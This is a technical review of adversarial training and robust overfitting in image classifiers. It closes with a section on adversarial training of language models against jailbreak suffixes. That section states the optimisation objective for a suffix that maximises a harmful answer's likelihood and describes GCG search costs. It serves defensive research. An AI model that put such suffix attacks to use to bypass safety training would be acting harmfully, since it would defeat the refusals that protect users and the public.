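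A linear classifier is fragile on these data for the same reason as on data with many weak Gaussian coordinates. An adversary can shift all $d$ features at once, so a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt d$ changes the prediction. A network with thresholds can ignore any feature whose measured strength is too small to indicate that the feature is present. Shifting the absent features then has almost no effect, and the network withstands perturbations of length up to nearly $1/\sqrt k$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=28$, the two lengths are about 0.01 and 0.19.

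Clean training gets most of the way to the robust network, in stages:

1. By chance, some hidden units start out slightly more aligned with one feature than with the others. That alignment grows fastest, while accuracy is still near 50%.
2. Once units have specialised, the loss falls. Every gradient step also adds a little of the direction that correlates with the label on average, and this direction is a mixture of *all* the features.
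3. A typical specialised unit ends up, in simplified form, as

$$w\approx M_j+\Theta\Big(\frac kd\Big)\sum_{j'\ne j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'},$$

where $w^*_{j'}$ is the weight of feature $j'$ in the label.

Allen-Zhu and Li call this sum a dense mixture. With the constants set to 1 in the example above, a typical clean input of length 1 changes the mixture's response by about 0.003, because only 28 features are present and their signs vary. A perturbation of length 1 along the mixture changes it by 0.28. Because the response to clean data is so small, clean training creates almost no pressure to remove the mixture, and more data or longer training does not help. The mixture also points in the same direction in every independently trained network, which would explain why an attack on one network often works on another.

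Adversarial training removes the mixtures and otherwise leaves the features nearly unchanged. In the theorem, the total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their total squared length, yet the robust error falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The adversary takes a single gradient step of fixed length, but the resulting network withstands *any* perturbation within the budget. The analysis starts adversarial training from a clean-trained network and raises the thresholds on a preset schedule rather than learning them.

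On CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how far adversarial training rotates the features of AlexNet and ResNet-34. In both networks, most features stayed close to their clean-trained versions and far from initialisation. Adversarial training raised the ResNet-34's robust accuracy against a small $\ell_2$ attack from 0% to over 42%.

They also proved that the kernel version of their network cannot match this robustness. No function built from its neural tangent features does meaningfully better than guessing against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations as small as $k^{-100}$, while the adversarially trained network withstands perturbations of about $k^{-1.76}$. This lower bound holds even when a linear classifier can solve the clean problem.

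The theory explains where robustness comes from, but robust overfitting does not arise in it, because the training set is as large as the proof needs and adversarial training stops after a set time. The theory also implies that if the attack faded, as it does in Fu and Wang's model, and clean training resumed, even a network that started from perfectly pure features would accumulate dense mixtures again.

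### Signal first, noise later

Feature-learning theory models robust overfitting using data in which some of what the network can learn is useless. Li and Li (2023) take this approach in *Why clean generalization and robust overfitting both happen in adversarial training*. As Fu and Wang summarise it, a two-layer convolutional network gradually memorises the random noise in individual training examples, which does not help it on new examples under attack. Fu and Wang object that the account is limited to shallow networks and does not explain how a network loses robustness it already had.

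Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, give a version with explicit stages, which partly answers the second objection. Each input is a set of patches. One patch carries a signal of strength $\alpha$ whose sign is the label, and the others contain Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_n$ per coordinate. The signal is robust because $\alpha$ exceeds the attack budget $\epsilon$. In a few training examples, which Lee and Chung call unlearnable, the signal patch carries a different, equally strong signal that the network cannot represent because its weights are kept perpendicular to it. The unlearnable examples take the place of a weak signal, smaller than $\epsilon$, which an attack could erase just as it erases small means in the Gaussian models.

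The network applies a cubic activation to each patch and adds up the results. With a cubic activation, a small response grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so it stays small for a long time and then rises abruptly. Every learnable example pushes the signal weight in the same direction. The noise of one particular example gets a push only from that example, which contributes $1/N$ of the gradient when there are $N$ examples. For initial weights of size $\sigma_0$ and learning rate $\eta$, the two growth times are, up to logarithmic factors,

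$$T_{\text{signal}}\sim\frac{1}{\eta\,\sigma_0\,\alpha^3},\qquad T_{\text{noise}}\sim\frac{N}{\eta\,\sigma_0\,\sigma_n^3d^{3/2}},\qquad \frac{T_{\text{noise}}}{T_{\text{signal}}}\sim N\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_n\sqrt d}\Big)^3.$$

The theorem assumes a signal strong enough to make this ratio at least 1, so the network learns the signal before it can memorise noise. If every example is learnable, learning the signal makes the loss small on all of them, the gradients vanish, and the noise responses stay at their initial level. The robust test error then tends to zero. An unlearnable example keeps a large loss because the signal weight does not reduce it. Its gradient persists, and only its noise is left to fit. Once that noise response has grown, the robust test error is at least about one half, even on new examples whose signal the network has learned.

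Memorising even one training example can make robust accuracy collapse while hardly reducing clean accuracy. Let $\alpha=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\sigma_n=0.01$, $d=10{,}000$ and $N=100$, so that the memorisation time is about 100 times the signal time. Suppose one unit responds with strength 1 to the signal and another with strength 1 to the noise of a single training example. In high dimensions, new noise is nearly perpendicular to old noise, so the memorising unit responds to a clean test input with a strength of only about 0.01. An $\ell_\infty$ attack on a noise patch can raise that response to about 8, while an attack on the signal patch lowers the signal response only to 0.9. After cubing, the noise response is several hundred times the signal response.

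In this model, the training adversary may alter only the signal patch, a restriction that Lee and Chung take from Li and Li, whereas the test adversary may alter the whole input. Lee and Chung present the restriction as an idealisation that makes the failure more striking, but the failure may depend on it. With the numbers above, an unrestricted training attack could overwrite one example's noise with another's. Two unlearnable examples with opposite labels would then be indistinguishable, and the network could not fit both robustly by memorising them. Networks that reach high robust accuracy on their training images must rely on details that the budget cannot erase, so a more faithful model would need larger noise relative to $\epsilon$.

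The theorem also describes a more severe failure than occurs in practice. Between a constant number and about $\log d$ unlearnable examples are enough to push the robust error to one half, whereas real networks lose only part of their robust accuracy.

Lee and Chung study adversarial distillation, in which a student network trains on attacked inputs but imitates the output probabilities of a robust teacher. According to their theory, the teacher's predictions should be uncertain on examples the student cannot learn. If the teacher assigns probability one half to each class on such an example, a student whose output is near zero already matches it, so training does not push the student to memorise anything. A confident teacher has the same effect as a hard label.

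Their experiments support the role of unlearnable images in robust overfitting. They trained 60 ResNet-18s with six methods and ten random seeds. At their peak robust accuracy, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The count was 8,979 for a small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for a large WideResNet-34-10. Replacing up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones made robust overfitting steadily worse under PGD training, but not under distillation from an uncertain teacher. Across five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.2 points with a confident teacher and 0.5 with an uncertain one. The two teachers were different networks and may have differed in relevant ways besides confidence.

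### Telling the accounts apart

All of these theories imply that early stopping helps, so its success in practice doesn't support one over another. Varying the sample size is not a much better test. In the memorisation model, more examples delay the harmful phase in direct proportion. In Fu and Wang's model, adding examples can lower the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix but never raise it, which also tends to delay the return to the clean solution.

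| | AT degeneration | Flattened kernel fit | Noise memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network late in training | the clean-trained one | fits the labels, flat at each training input | learned signal plus memorised noise |
| What early stopping preserves | uneven fitting of examples | regularisation | a network without memorised noise |
| Effect of greater width | closer match to the theory | closer match to the theory | fewer unlearnable examples, if width adds capacity |
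| Effect of more data | slowest part of the fit no faster | not derived | memorisation delayed in proportion |
| Late robust accuracy on training data | falls towards the clean-trained level | stays high for small budgets | keeps rising |

Varying network width better distinguishes the two explanations of robust overfitting. If AT degeneration is the main cause, robust overfitting should persist as networks widen, and their late predictions should come to resemble those of clean-trained networks. If unlearnable examples are the cause, a larger network that can represent more of the data should have less to memorise. However, a larger network may also memorise more easily, and the memorisation theorem does not establish which effect is larger.

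The most telling measurement is robust accuracy on the *training* images, late in training, under a fixed-budget attack with random starts. If the network is returning to its clean-trained state, it should become vulnerable on training images as well as new ones, whereas a network that memorises or flattens around each training point should keep improving on the training images. Lee and Chung show that robust training accuracy keeps rising while robust test accuracy falls, the usual pattern in robust overfitting. This counts against AT degeneration as the main explanation, though the fading that Fu and Wang describe could still contribute.

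Choosing between memorisation and flattening is harder. The replacement experiment fits memorisation well, but difficult images also make the labels change more abruptly between neighbouring inputs, which would make a flattened kernel fit steeper there too. Training only on learnable images while raising the budget and the training time could help separate the two explanations. In the memorisation model, the noise responses then stay at their initial level, and robust accuracy should hold. Under the kernel account, overfitting should still occur, and sooner at larger budgets.

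## Experiments on image classifiers that test the proxies' assumptions

Experiments on trained image classifiers can test several of the proxies' assumptions. The two-stage proxy assumes an attack computed once stays useful while the classifier changes. Gradient penalties assume the loss is nearly linear across the perturbation budget, and kernel theories assume the network is nearly linear in its parameters. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and use CIFAR-10. They measure robust accuracy with PGD, so a stronger attack could lower any of the robust accuracies reported below.

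### Attacks computed in advance

The two-stage proxy fails when the second classifier learns the label from the frozen perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that perturbations of real images can carry this kind of information. They perturbed images adversarially, gave them wrong labels and trained a classifier on them. The classifier still predicted the true labels of ordinary test images better than chance (summarised in Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022, *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*).

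The two-Gaussian example from the section on the two-stage proxy shows how this is possible. The class means are $\pm(1,\,0.2)$, the clean classifier has two positive weights, and the budget is 0.5. Suppose we give every training example a random new label $t=\pm1$ and shift it by $0.5\,t$ in both coordinates, which is the attack that pushes the clean classifier's output towards $t$. The new labels are unrelated to the true classes, so only the shifts predict them. A least-squares fit gives weights proportional to $(0.21,\,0.44)$. This classifier is 73% accurate on clean test data, because the attack shifted examples along directions that separate the true classes. Its robust accuracy is 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

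Changing the labels isolates the information in the perturbations, but it does not test the two-stage proxy, which keeps the true labels. With true labels, the attack moves each example away from its class, so the perturbation and the original signal point in opposite directions. This is why, when the proxy trained on the Gaussian example with true labels, the strong first feature kept its sign and the weak second one changed sign.

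Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, altering the training images to remove features that an adversary can easily exploit. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with some robustness. A fixed dataset can therefore give a classifier some robustness if it removes fragile features instead of reversing them. The equilibrium attack in the linear game of Balcan and colleagues also removes them.

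For very wide networks trained on clean data, adversarial attacks can be computed without access to the network. Tsilivis and Kempe trained two-layer networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units to separate cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, using a small learning rate to keep them close to the lazy regime. They then computed $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 8/255 from the closed-form neural tangent kernel, which requires only the architecture and the training data. Throughout training, these attacks lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, and both eventually drove it to zero. The experiment supports computing attacks in advance, but it doesn't show that a single attack works throughout training, because Tsilivis and Kempe computed a new one for each stage.

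This result does not carry over to ordinary networks. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022), Loo, Hasani and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a budget of 4/255. They saved attacks from different stages of training and tested them on the final network. They measured a saved attack's effectiveness as the accuracy loss it caused divided by the loss from a fresh attack, so a value of 1 means that the two are equally effective. Attacks computed from the initial kernel had no effect on the final network, whether training was clean or adversarial. Under clean training, the effectiveness of saved attacks rose steeply over the first 15 epochs (passes through the training data). It rose more slowly under adversarial training, so an attack saved early in adversarial training is a poorer substitute for a fresh one.

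The two-stage proxy differs more from adversarial training, because it attacks a clean-trained network and then trains a different one on the result. For linear models with a small budget, the error from freezing is of order $\epsilon^2$, but there is no corresponding argument for a network whose features change.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, first on clean images and then on examples from a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. An epoch took 25 seconds with clean images and 90 seconds with the attack, so using clean images for the first 100 epochs cut total training time from 18,000 to 11,500 seconds, and using them for 140 cut it to 8,900. Li and colleagues report clean and robust accuracy close to that of full adversarial training in both cases. For a related training method,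 delaying the switch until epoch 160 lowered performance slightly.

This result supports a simplification in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of feature purification, where adversarial training starts from a clean-trained network. It does not support assuming a frozen adversary, because the attack was recomputed at every step after the switch to adversarial training. The shortened procedure follows a different trajectory from full adversarial training but reaches a classifier of similar accuracy.

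### Catastrophic overfitting and local linearity

Single-step training is a demanding test of local linearity, because FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear across the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 using FGSM from a random starting point, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Earlier work, which used fewer training epochs, had recommended an attack step of 10/255. When Rice and colleagues trained to convergence with sudden cuts in the learning rate, this step size eventually caused catastrophic overfitting. Reducing it to 7/255 prevented this.

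The two step sizes lead to similar perturbations. If the starting point is uniform within the ball and the attack clips its result to 8 pixel levels, a step of 10 moves a pixel by 6.9 levels on average in the direction of the gradient's sign, and a step of 7 moves it by 5.5. So the failure depended on a difference of less than two pixel levels. This is consistent with a linear approximation of the loss holding only up to a certain distance, but it doesn't prove it, because the smaller step also makes the endpoints more varied.

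Training length also matters for the proxies. Training against a single-step attack can produce a network on which that attack stops working, so local linearity is not a fixed property of the architecture and the data. Finding that the loss is nearly linear early in training therefore does not justify using a first-order proxy for the rest of it.

Rice and colleagues distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. A network that has overfitted catastrophically is vulnerable to PGD even on its training images, so a PGD attack on one training batch can detect the problem. Robust overfitting appears only on new images, under the same kind of attack that the network trained against. FGSM training with the smaller step avoided catastrophic overfitting, but its robust accuracy still fell from a peak of 46.3% to 40.2% by the end of training. Solving the inner problem well enough to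 avoid catastrophic overfitting therefore does not prevent robust overfitting.

It is less clear why a network abandons robust features during FGSM training. Li and colleagues suggest that the single-step attack leaves a shortcut in the training images, a pattern that predicts the label there but not in test images. To test this, they deliberately created a shortcut by applying the same random alteration, such as a rotation, to every image in a batch, whereas data augmentation usually alters each image independently. They trained the network with a PGD-based method called TE that normally avoids robust overfitting. The network lost robustness on test images much as an FGSM-trained network does, and the two networks had similar kernels.

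The result shows that changing the data can induce a similar collapse, but how this collapse relates to local linearity is uncertain. TE uses a ten-step attack, so the errors of a single-step attack cannot explain its collapse. Either a shortcut in the data is enough to destroy robustness, or two different failures produce similar accuracy curves and kernels. Comparing the slope of the loss at several points along the attack, before and after the collapse, would help distinguish these possibilities.

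Li and colleagues also found that adding different noise to each image in a batch prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attribute this to the noise breaking the shortcut, but noise would also help if the cause were a failure of local linearity, so the result does not favour either explanation. In the earlier example of a loss that changes by $at(1-t/\epsilon)$, a full-length step does not raise the loss. If noise spreads the endpoints evenly between 0 and $\epsilon$, the loss rises by $a\epsilon/6$ on average, so training again penalises a large $a$.

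Catastrophic overfitting also changes the features a network uses. Li and colleagues computed a separate kernel for each class on adversarial images and measured how well it aligned with the labels of every class. Each kernel aligned best with its own class in networks trained with PGD or TE, but the alignments were disordered in networks trained with FGSM or on clean images. Tsilivis and Kempe found that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the kernel's largest eigenvalues had less weight under FGSM training than under clean training. They suggest this is related to catastrophic overfitting. A proxy that holds the network's features fixed and models only the attack's errors would miss this part of the failure.

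### Kernel measurements during training

Researchers can test whether an ordinary network's neural tangent kernel stays fixed by computing it from the network's actual gradients at successive stages of training, using a few hundred images. To compare two kernel matrices $K_1$ and $K_2$, the three studies below use the distance

$$d(K_1,K_2)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1^\top K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F},$$

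where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance is zero when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so it measures changes in the pattern of similarities between images and ignores overall growth.

| | Tsilivis and Kempe | Loo and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | six-layer convolutional | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 4/255, repeated at 8/255 | 8/255 |
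| Training | 200 epochs, constant learning rate | 100 epochs | 200 epochs, learning rate cut at 100 and 150 |
| Kernel in adversarial training | rotates quickly, then nearly static after a few epochs | close to its final form within 30 epochs | nearly static from epoch 10 to 100, then changes sharply |

All three studies found large changes at the start of training, so none of these networks was lazy from initialisation. In Tsilivis and Kempe's network, the kernel moved further in adversarial training than in clean training but settled earlier. It also grew far less, ending orders of magnitude smaller overall than the clean-trained kernel. A large kernel entry means that fitting one image strongly affects the prediction on another, and Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that a robust network should treat images as similar less readily.

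Adversarial training also concentrated more of the kernel's weight in its 20 largest eigenvalues. Tsilivis and Kempe split the predictions of fixed kernels into one part per eigenvector and attacked each part with FGSM. The parts with the largest eigenvalues tended to be the most robust. Adversarial training may therefore increase the network's reliance on its most robust features, although the result for fixed kernels might not hold for the learned ones.

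Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether a classifier could be made robust by keeping only the most robust features of the fixed kernel. The resulting classifier gained some robustness when distinguishing cars from aeroplanes, but on the ten classes of MNIST they could not get useful accuracy without giving up robustness. This counts against explanations in which adversarial training merely selects from the features present at initialisation. It is less direct evidence against Fu and Wang's theory, in which adversarial training changes how quickly the network fits each example, not which eigenvectors it keeps.

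Loo and colleagues had described an early period of kernel learning followed by nearly linear training. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained networks for longer and found the same two periods before epoch 100, but the kernel began to change sharply again after the first cut in the learning rate and continued to do so until training ended. Loo and colleagues had also found that the kernel's effective rank, which measures how evenly its weight is spread over the eigenvectors, was higher in robust networks. Li and colleagues found that after the learning-rate cut it was similar for networks trained on clean, FGSM and PGD examples, so it no longer indicated robustness.

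Li and colleagues measured kernels on both clean and adversarial images. In robust networks, the kernels of separate classes specialised only slightly on adversarial images. Specialisation on clean images did not vary with robustness. Fu and Wang's infinite-width formula contains only the kernel at clean inputs, but in the ResNet-18s the results differed between clean and adversarial inputs.

The studies disagree about how much the kernels from adversarial and standard training differ in the first period. Loo and colleagues found that adversarial training produced a distinct kernel. When they switched a network from clean to adversarial training at epoch 50, its kernel changed again, though much less than it had at the start. Li and colleagues instead concluded that different training methods reach the same kernel in the first period and separate only after the learning-rate cut. They used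 a larger budget than Loo and colleagues' main experiment, which should increase the early difference, not remove it.

This may be partly because the distance responds weakly to small eigenvalues. Suppose one kernel has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and another has the same eigenvectors but eigenvalues 1 and 0. The second lacks a whole feature, but the distance between them is only 0.005. Robustness can depend on small changes like this, as it does on the dense mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory. Two kernels that are nearly the same by this measure may therefore support very different robust accuracies.

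### Training on frozen features

Loo and colleagues tested more directly what a learned kernel contributes to robustness. They froze the kernel partway through training and trained a linear model on its features:

1. Train a ResNet-18 for $t$ epochs, on clean or adversarial images, to reach parameters $\theta_t$.
2. Replace the network by its first-order expansion around $\theta_t$ and subtract the network's own output. This leaves
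$$f_{\text{cen}}(x)=(\theta-\theta_t)^\top\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_t}(x).$$
3. Train this model for another 100 epochs, again on clean or adversarial images.

The new model outputs zero for every image at first, so whatever it learns comes from the frozen features and the second period of training. Loo and colleagues call this centred training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 4/255, averaged over three runs. The learned features come from networks trained for 100 epochs.

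| Frozen features | Images in second period | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | clean | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| Random initialisation | adversarial | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Clean-trained network | clean | 85.1% | 41.4% |
| Clean-trained network | adversarial | 84.9% | 76.1% |
| Adversarially trained network | clean | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| Adversarially trained network | adversarial | 81.2% | 57.5% |

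Ordinary adversarial training, with nothing frozen, reached 81.6% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy.

Adversarial training on the features at initialisation reached only about chance accuracy. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' theorem on lazy training, although the theorem concerns two-layer networks. By contrast, features from an adversarially trained network gave a robust classifier even when the second period contained no adversarial examples. So a network that is linear in its parameters can be robust if it is given good features, but theories that linearise at initialisation do not explain where those features come from.

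The highest robust accuracy in the table, 76.1%, came from the features of a clean-trained network. Surprisingly, this suggests that adversarial training is better at using features than at learning them. Loo and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. Clean training may find the broad structure of the data before adversarial training adjusts the details, and separating the two tasks may make adversarial training more stable.

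Another possibility is that PGD underestimates the damage an attacker can do to these models. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against linearised ones. This is a particular concern if the network uses ReLU units, as ResNets normally do. In an ordinary network, such a hidden unit computes $a\max(w^\top x,0)$. After linearisation and centring, a change $\Delta$ in its weights contributes $a\Delta^\top x$ to the output when $w^\top x>0$ and nothing when $w^\top x<0$. The output therefore jumps as the input crosses $w^\top x=0$. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump, so a gradient attack on a linearised network with many such units misses part of how the output changes.

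PGD reduced the robust accuracy of the model with randomly initialised features to zero, so it works against at least some linearised networks. But the best model lost only 9 points of accuracy under attack, compared with 30 for ordinary adversarial training. Loo and colleagues also found that attacks computed on centred models were much less effective against fully trained networks than attacks computed on ordinary or linearised models. An attack that does not use the model's gradients would be a better test. Until such an attack confirms the 76.1% figure, it is weak evidence that frozen features improve on full adversarial training.

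The same problem affects Loo and colleagues' comparison of frozen and moving features. They adversarially trained a network for ten epochs, then trained it further on clean images with its original output subtracted. Robust accuracy reached 62.1% with the kernel frozen but 45.0% with ordinary SGD at a learning rate of 0.0001, even though the kernel had moved by a distance of only 0.014. Either this small change in the kernel destroyed much of the robustness, or the linearised model was harder for PGD to attack.

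Batch normalisation complicates these comparisons further. Loo and colleagues had to freeze the layers' running averages to keep the features fixed. When they let the averages change in the experiment above, the centred model's clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 30.8% and its robust accuracy from 62.1% to 19.5%. Li and colleagues removed the running averages from ResNet-18 and used the statistics of each batch instead. This changed robust test accuracy substantially but hardly affected clean accuracy. Most theoretical proxies omit batch normalisation, so they cannot explain this difference.

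### Linearising partway through adversarial training

Tsilivis and Kempe ran a test closer to full adversarial training. They adversarially trained their six-layer CIFAR-10 network for 0, 25 or 50 epochs, then replaced it with its first-order expansion and continued training. The adversary attacked the linearised model at every step, so the experiment simplified only the network. Unlike in centred training, the linearised model kept the network's existing output as a starting point.

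Training did not collapse after linearisation, but it stagnated compared with training of the full network. Earlier linearisation led to a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. Linearisation at epoch 25 still made a difference, even though the kernel was nearly static after a few epochs. The small remaining changes in the kernel may matter for robustness, as the weakness of the distance measure would suggest.

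This is useful evidence for a two-part theory, with a nonlinear account of how the network learns its features and a linear account of what follows. The linear part would reproduce only the qualitative trend at best, because the linearised model stops improving while the full network continues to improve. The theory would also need to specify when the first part ends, which the measurements don't settle. When the network is linearised at epoch 50, its kernel has almost stopped changing, but in Li and colleagues' runs the kernel changed again after epoch 100.

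Tsilivis and Kempe trained at a constant learning rate, so their experiment does not cover that later change in features. In the usual training schedule for CIFAR-10, the change begins at about the same time as robust overfitting. A linearisation made before the learning-rate cut therefore omits it, even though it occurs during the period that theories of robust overfitting need to explain.

### The size and timing of robust overfitting

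Rice and colleagues published the standard measurements of robust overfitting in 2020. For each dataset, they compared the highest robust test accuracy reached during training with the average over the last five epochs. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
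| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | +0.2 points |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | +0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | +1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | −2.4 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | −13.5 |

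The CIFAR-10 result for $\ell_\infty$ comes from a Wide ResNet, the ImageNet result from a ResNet-50, and the others from smaller ResNet-18s. On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a publicly released model. Its final accuracy varied by about 9 points between epochs, and it also lost a lot of clean accuracy. The ImageNet result therefore probably involves more than the failure seen on the smaller datasets.

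Choosing the best network by its test accuracy could exaggerate the fall, because some of the peak may be luck. Rice and colleagues checked this by holding out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and using them to decide when to stop training. The ResNet-18 chosen this way had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, against 53.3% for the one chosen by test accuracy, so very little of the fall is due to luck.

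On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust accuracy jumped after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then declined. The decline does not require a cut, since on SVHN, where training started from a lower learning rate, robust accuracy began to fall before any cut, and after only nine epochs under $\ell_2$ attacks. Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate gradually, which gave smoother curves, but robust overfitting still occurred and robust accuracy peaked lower than under the schedule with sudden cuts.

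### What the evidence favours

The rise in robust accuracy on the training images counts against Fu and Wang's theory of AT degeneration. The test results also count against it, because the late networks do not resemble the clean-trained solution. A clean-trained network has almost no robust accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 network in the table still had 48.6% on test images at the end of training, and its clean accuracy had risen by only half a point since the peak. Fu and Wang also assume a fixed kernel, but Li and colleagues saw the kernel change during this period.

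The memorisation theory explains these facts more easily. It predicts that robust accuracy should fall substantially while clean accuracy barely changes, and that more data should delay the failure. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images, labelled by a standard classifier, to the CIFAR-10 training set and found no severe robust overfitting. Robust accuracy fluctuated by several points from epoch to epoch instead of falling steadily. It peaked at 59.8% and averaged 52.9% at the end of training, about the same as with early stopping.

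More data would probably help under the flattened kernel fit of Zhang and Li too, since the function would have more training points to constrain it. Their theory has more trouble with regularisation. In kernel regression, a well-chosen penalty on the roughness of the function does the work of early stopping. Rice and colleagues tuned several regularisation methods on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and compared the networks at the end of training with the 53.1% that early stopping gave:

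- An $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights gave 44.8%.
- An $\ell_1$ penalty gave 47.0%.
- Cutout, which hides a random patch of each image, gave 51.2%.
- Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%.

The equivalence between early stopping and a ridge penalty therefore does not extend to these networks in any simple form. This does not disprove the kernel theory, because penalizing a network's weights is different from penalizing the roughness of its output.

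Lee and Chung's experiment with unlearnable images is still the strongest evidence for memorisation because it changed the suspected cause directly. However, it does not rule out the kernel account.

The results for network width are less clear. Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10 and found a clear gap between best and final robust accuracy at every width, which fits AT degeneration. But beyond a certain width, final robust accuracy improved, which does not fit a return to the clean-trained solution. The memorisation theory can explain the improvement, but it explains the remaining gap only if wider networks also memorise more easily, which is still unproven.

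## Proxies for adversarial training of language models

An attacker can change an image classifier's input by any small amount, whereas a language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Adversarial training usually aims to make a language model refuse harmful requests even when someone has reworded them or added text to bypass its safety training. Such altered requests are called jailbreak prompts. Researchers use linear transformers as proxies to make the training simple enough to analyse, and they use attacks on embeddings or on a smaller copy of the model to reduce the computation it requires.

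### Why the inner problem is harder for text

Many jailbreak attacks append a suffix of $m$ tokens to a harmful request $x$. The inner problem is to find the suffix that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$s^*=\arg\max_{s}\ \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x,s).$$

The trainer then raises the probability of a refusal given $x$ and $s^*$, and trains on ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The attacker and defender therefore have different objectives, as in the non-zero-sum game of Robey and colleagues.

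PGD cannot solve this problem directly, because tokens are discrete and cannot be changed by small amounts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ suffixes of length 20, so attacks have to rely on heuristic searches that run the model many times. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack for training, with 150 search iterations per prompt, compared with seven PGD steps for a CIFAR-10 image. A run of only 125 updates, with eight jailbreak prompts in each batch of 64 examples, took 9 to 20 hours, depending on the model and the suffix length.

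Training took 18 to 20 hours with 50-token suffixes and 12 to 14 hours with 20-token suffixes. But longer suffixes make stronger attacks, so it matters how long the training suffixes have to be. Fu and colleagues use a linear transformer to derive an answer.

### A linear transformer that learns regression from its prompt

The proxy model has a single attention layer without the softmax. Its prompt is a list of labelled examples $(x_i,y_i)$ followed by an unlabelled query $x_q$. The inputs are $d$-dimensional Gaussian vectors with covariance $\Lambda$, and the labels are $y=w^\top x$, with a new random $w$ for every prompt. The model has to infer $w$ from the examples and predict the query's label without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

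With a standard initialisation, most blocks of the weight matrices stay at zero throughout training. The prediction from $n$ examples then reduces to

$$\hat y=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i\Big)^{\!\top}Ux_q,$$

where $U$ is the product of the two blocks that do change. As the prompt gets longer, the average in brackets approaches $\Lambda w$, so $U=\Lambda^{-1}$ would eventually give the right answer.

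The prompt contains $N$ clean examples followed by $M$ examples that imitate a jailbreak suffix. The adversary may shift each of these $M$ inputs by up to $\epsilon$ in $\ell_2$ norm, but the labels stay the same. The adversary maximises half the squared error on the query and the model minimises it, so the game is zero-sum. The limit on each shift is essential because Anwar and colleagues had shown that an adversary with no limit can force any prediction by changing a single example.

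The proxy matches a real jailbreak better in the size of the perturbation than in the goal of the attack. Fu and colleagues point out that if each token is a vector with a single 1 in it, replacing one token with another shifts the vector by $\sqrt2$. Their main result assumes $\epsilon$ of order $\sqrt d$, which is about the length of a typical Gaussian input. In both cases the adversary can move an input by about its own length. However, a jailbreak is meant to produce a particular harmful answer, while any large error counts as success for the proxy's adversary.

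### An upper bound in place of the worst-case loss

Even for this model, the worst perturbation is hard to handle in general. Fu and colleagues therefore split the prediction error into four terms, apply the inequality $(a+b+c+e)^2\le4(a^2+b^2+c^2+e^2)$, and let the adversary maximise each term separately. Two of the terms vanish because of the zero blocks. With $n=N+M$, what remains is a loss that is never below the true one:

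$$\tilde L(U)=2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[(\Gamma\Lambda+\epsilon^2\psi I)\,U\Lambda U^\top\big]-4\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[U\Lambda^2\big]+2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Lambda,$$

$$\Gamma=\frac{n+1}{n}\Lambda+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Lambda}{n}I,\qquad \psi=\frac{M^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Lambda}{n^2}.$$

They prove that gradient flow from a small enough starting point drives this loss to its minimum exponentially fast, and that the weights converge to

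$$U_*=(\Gamma\Lambda+\epsilon^2\psi I)^{-1}\Lambda.$$

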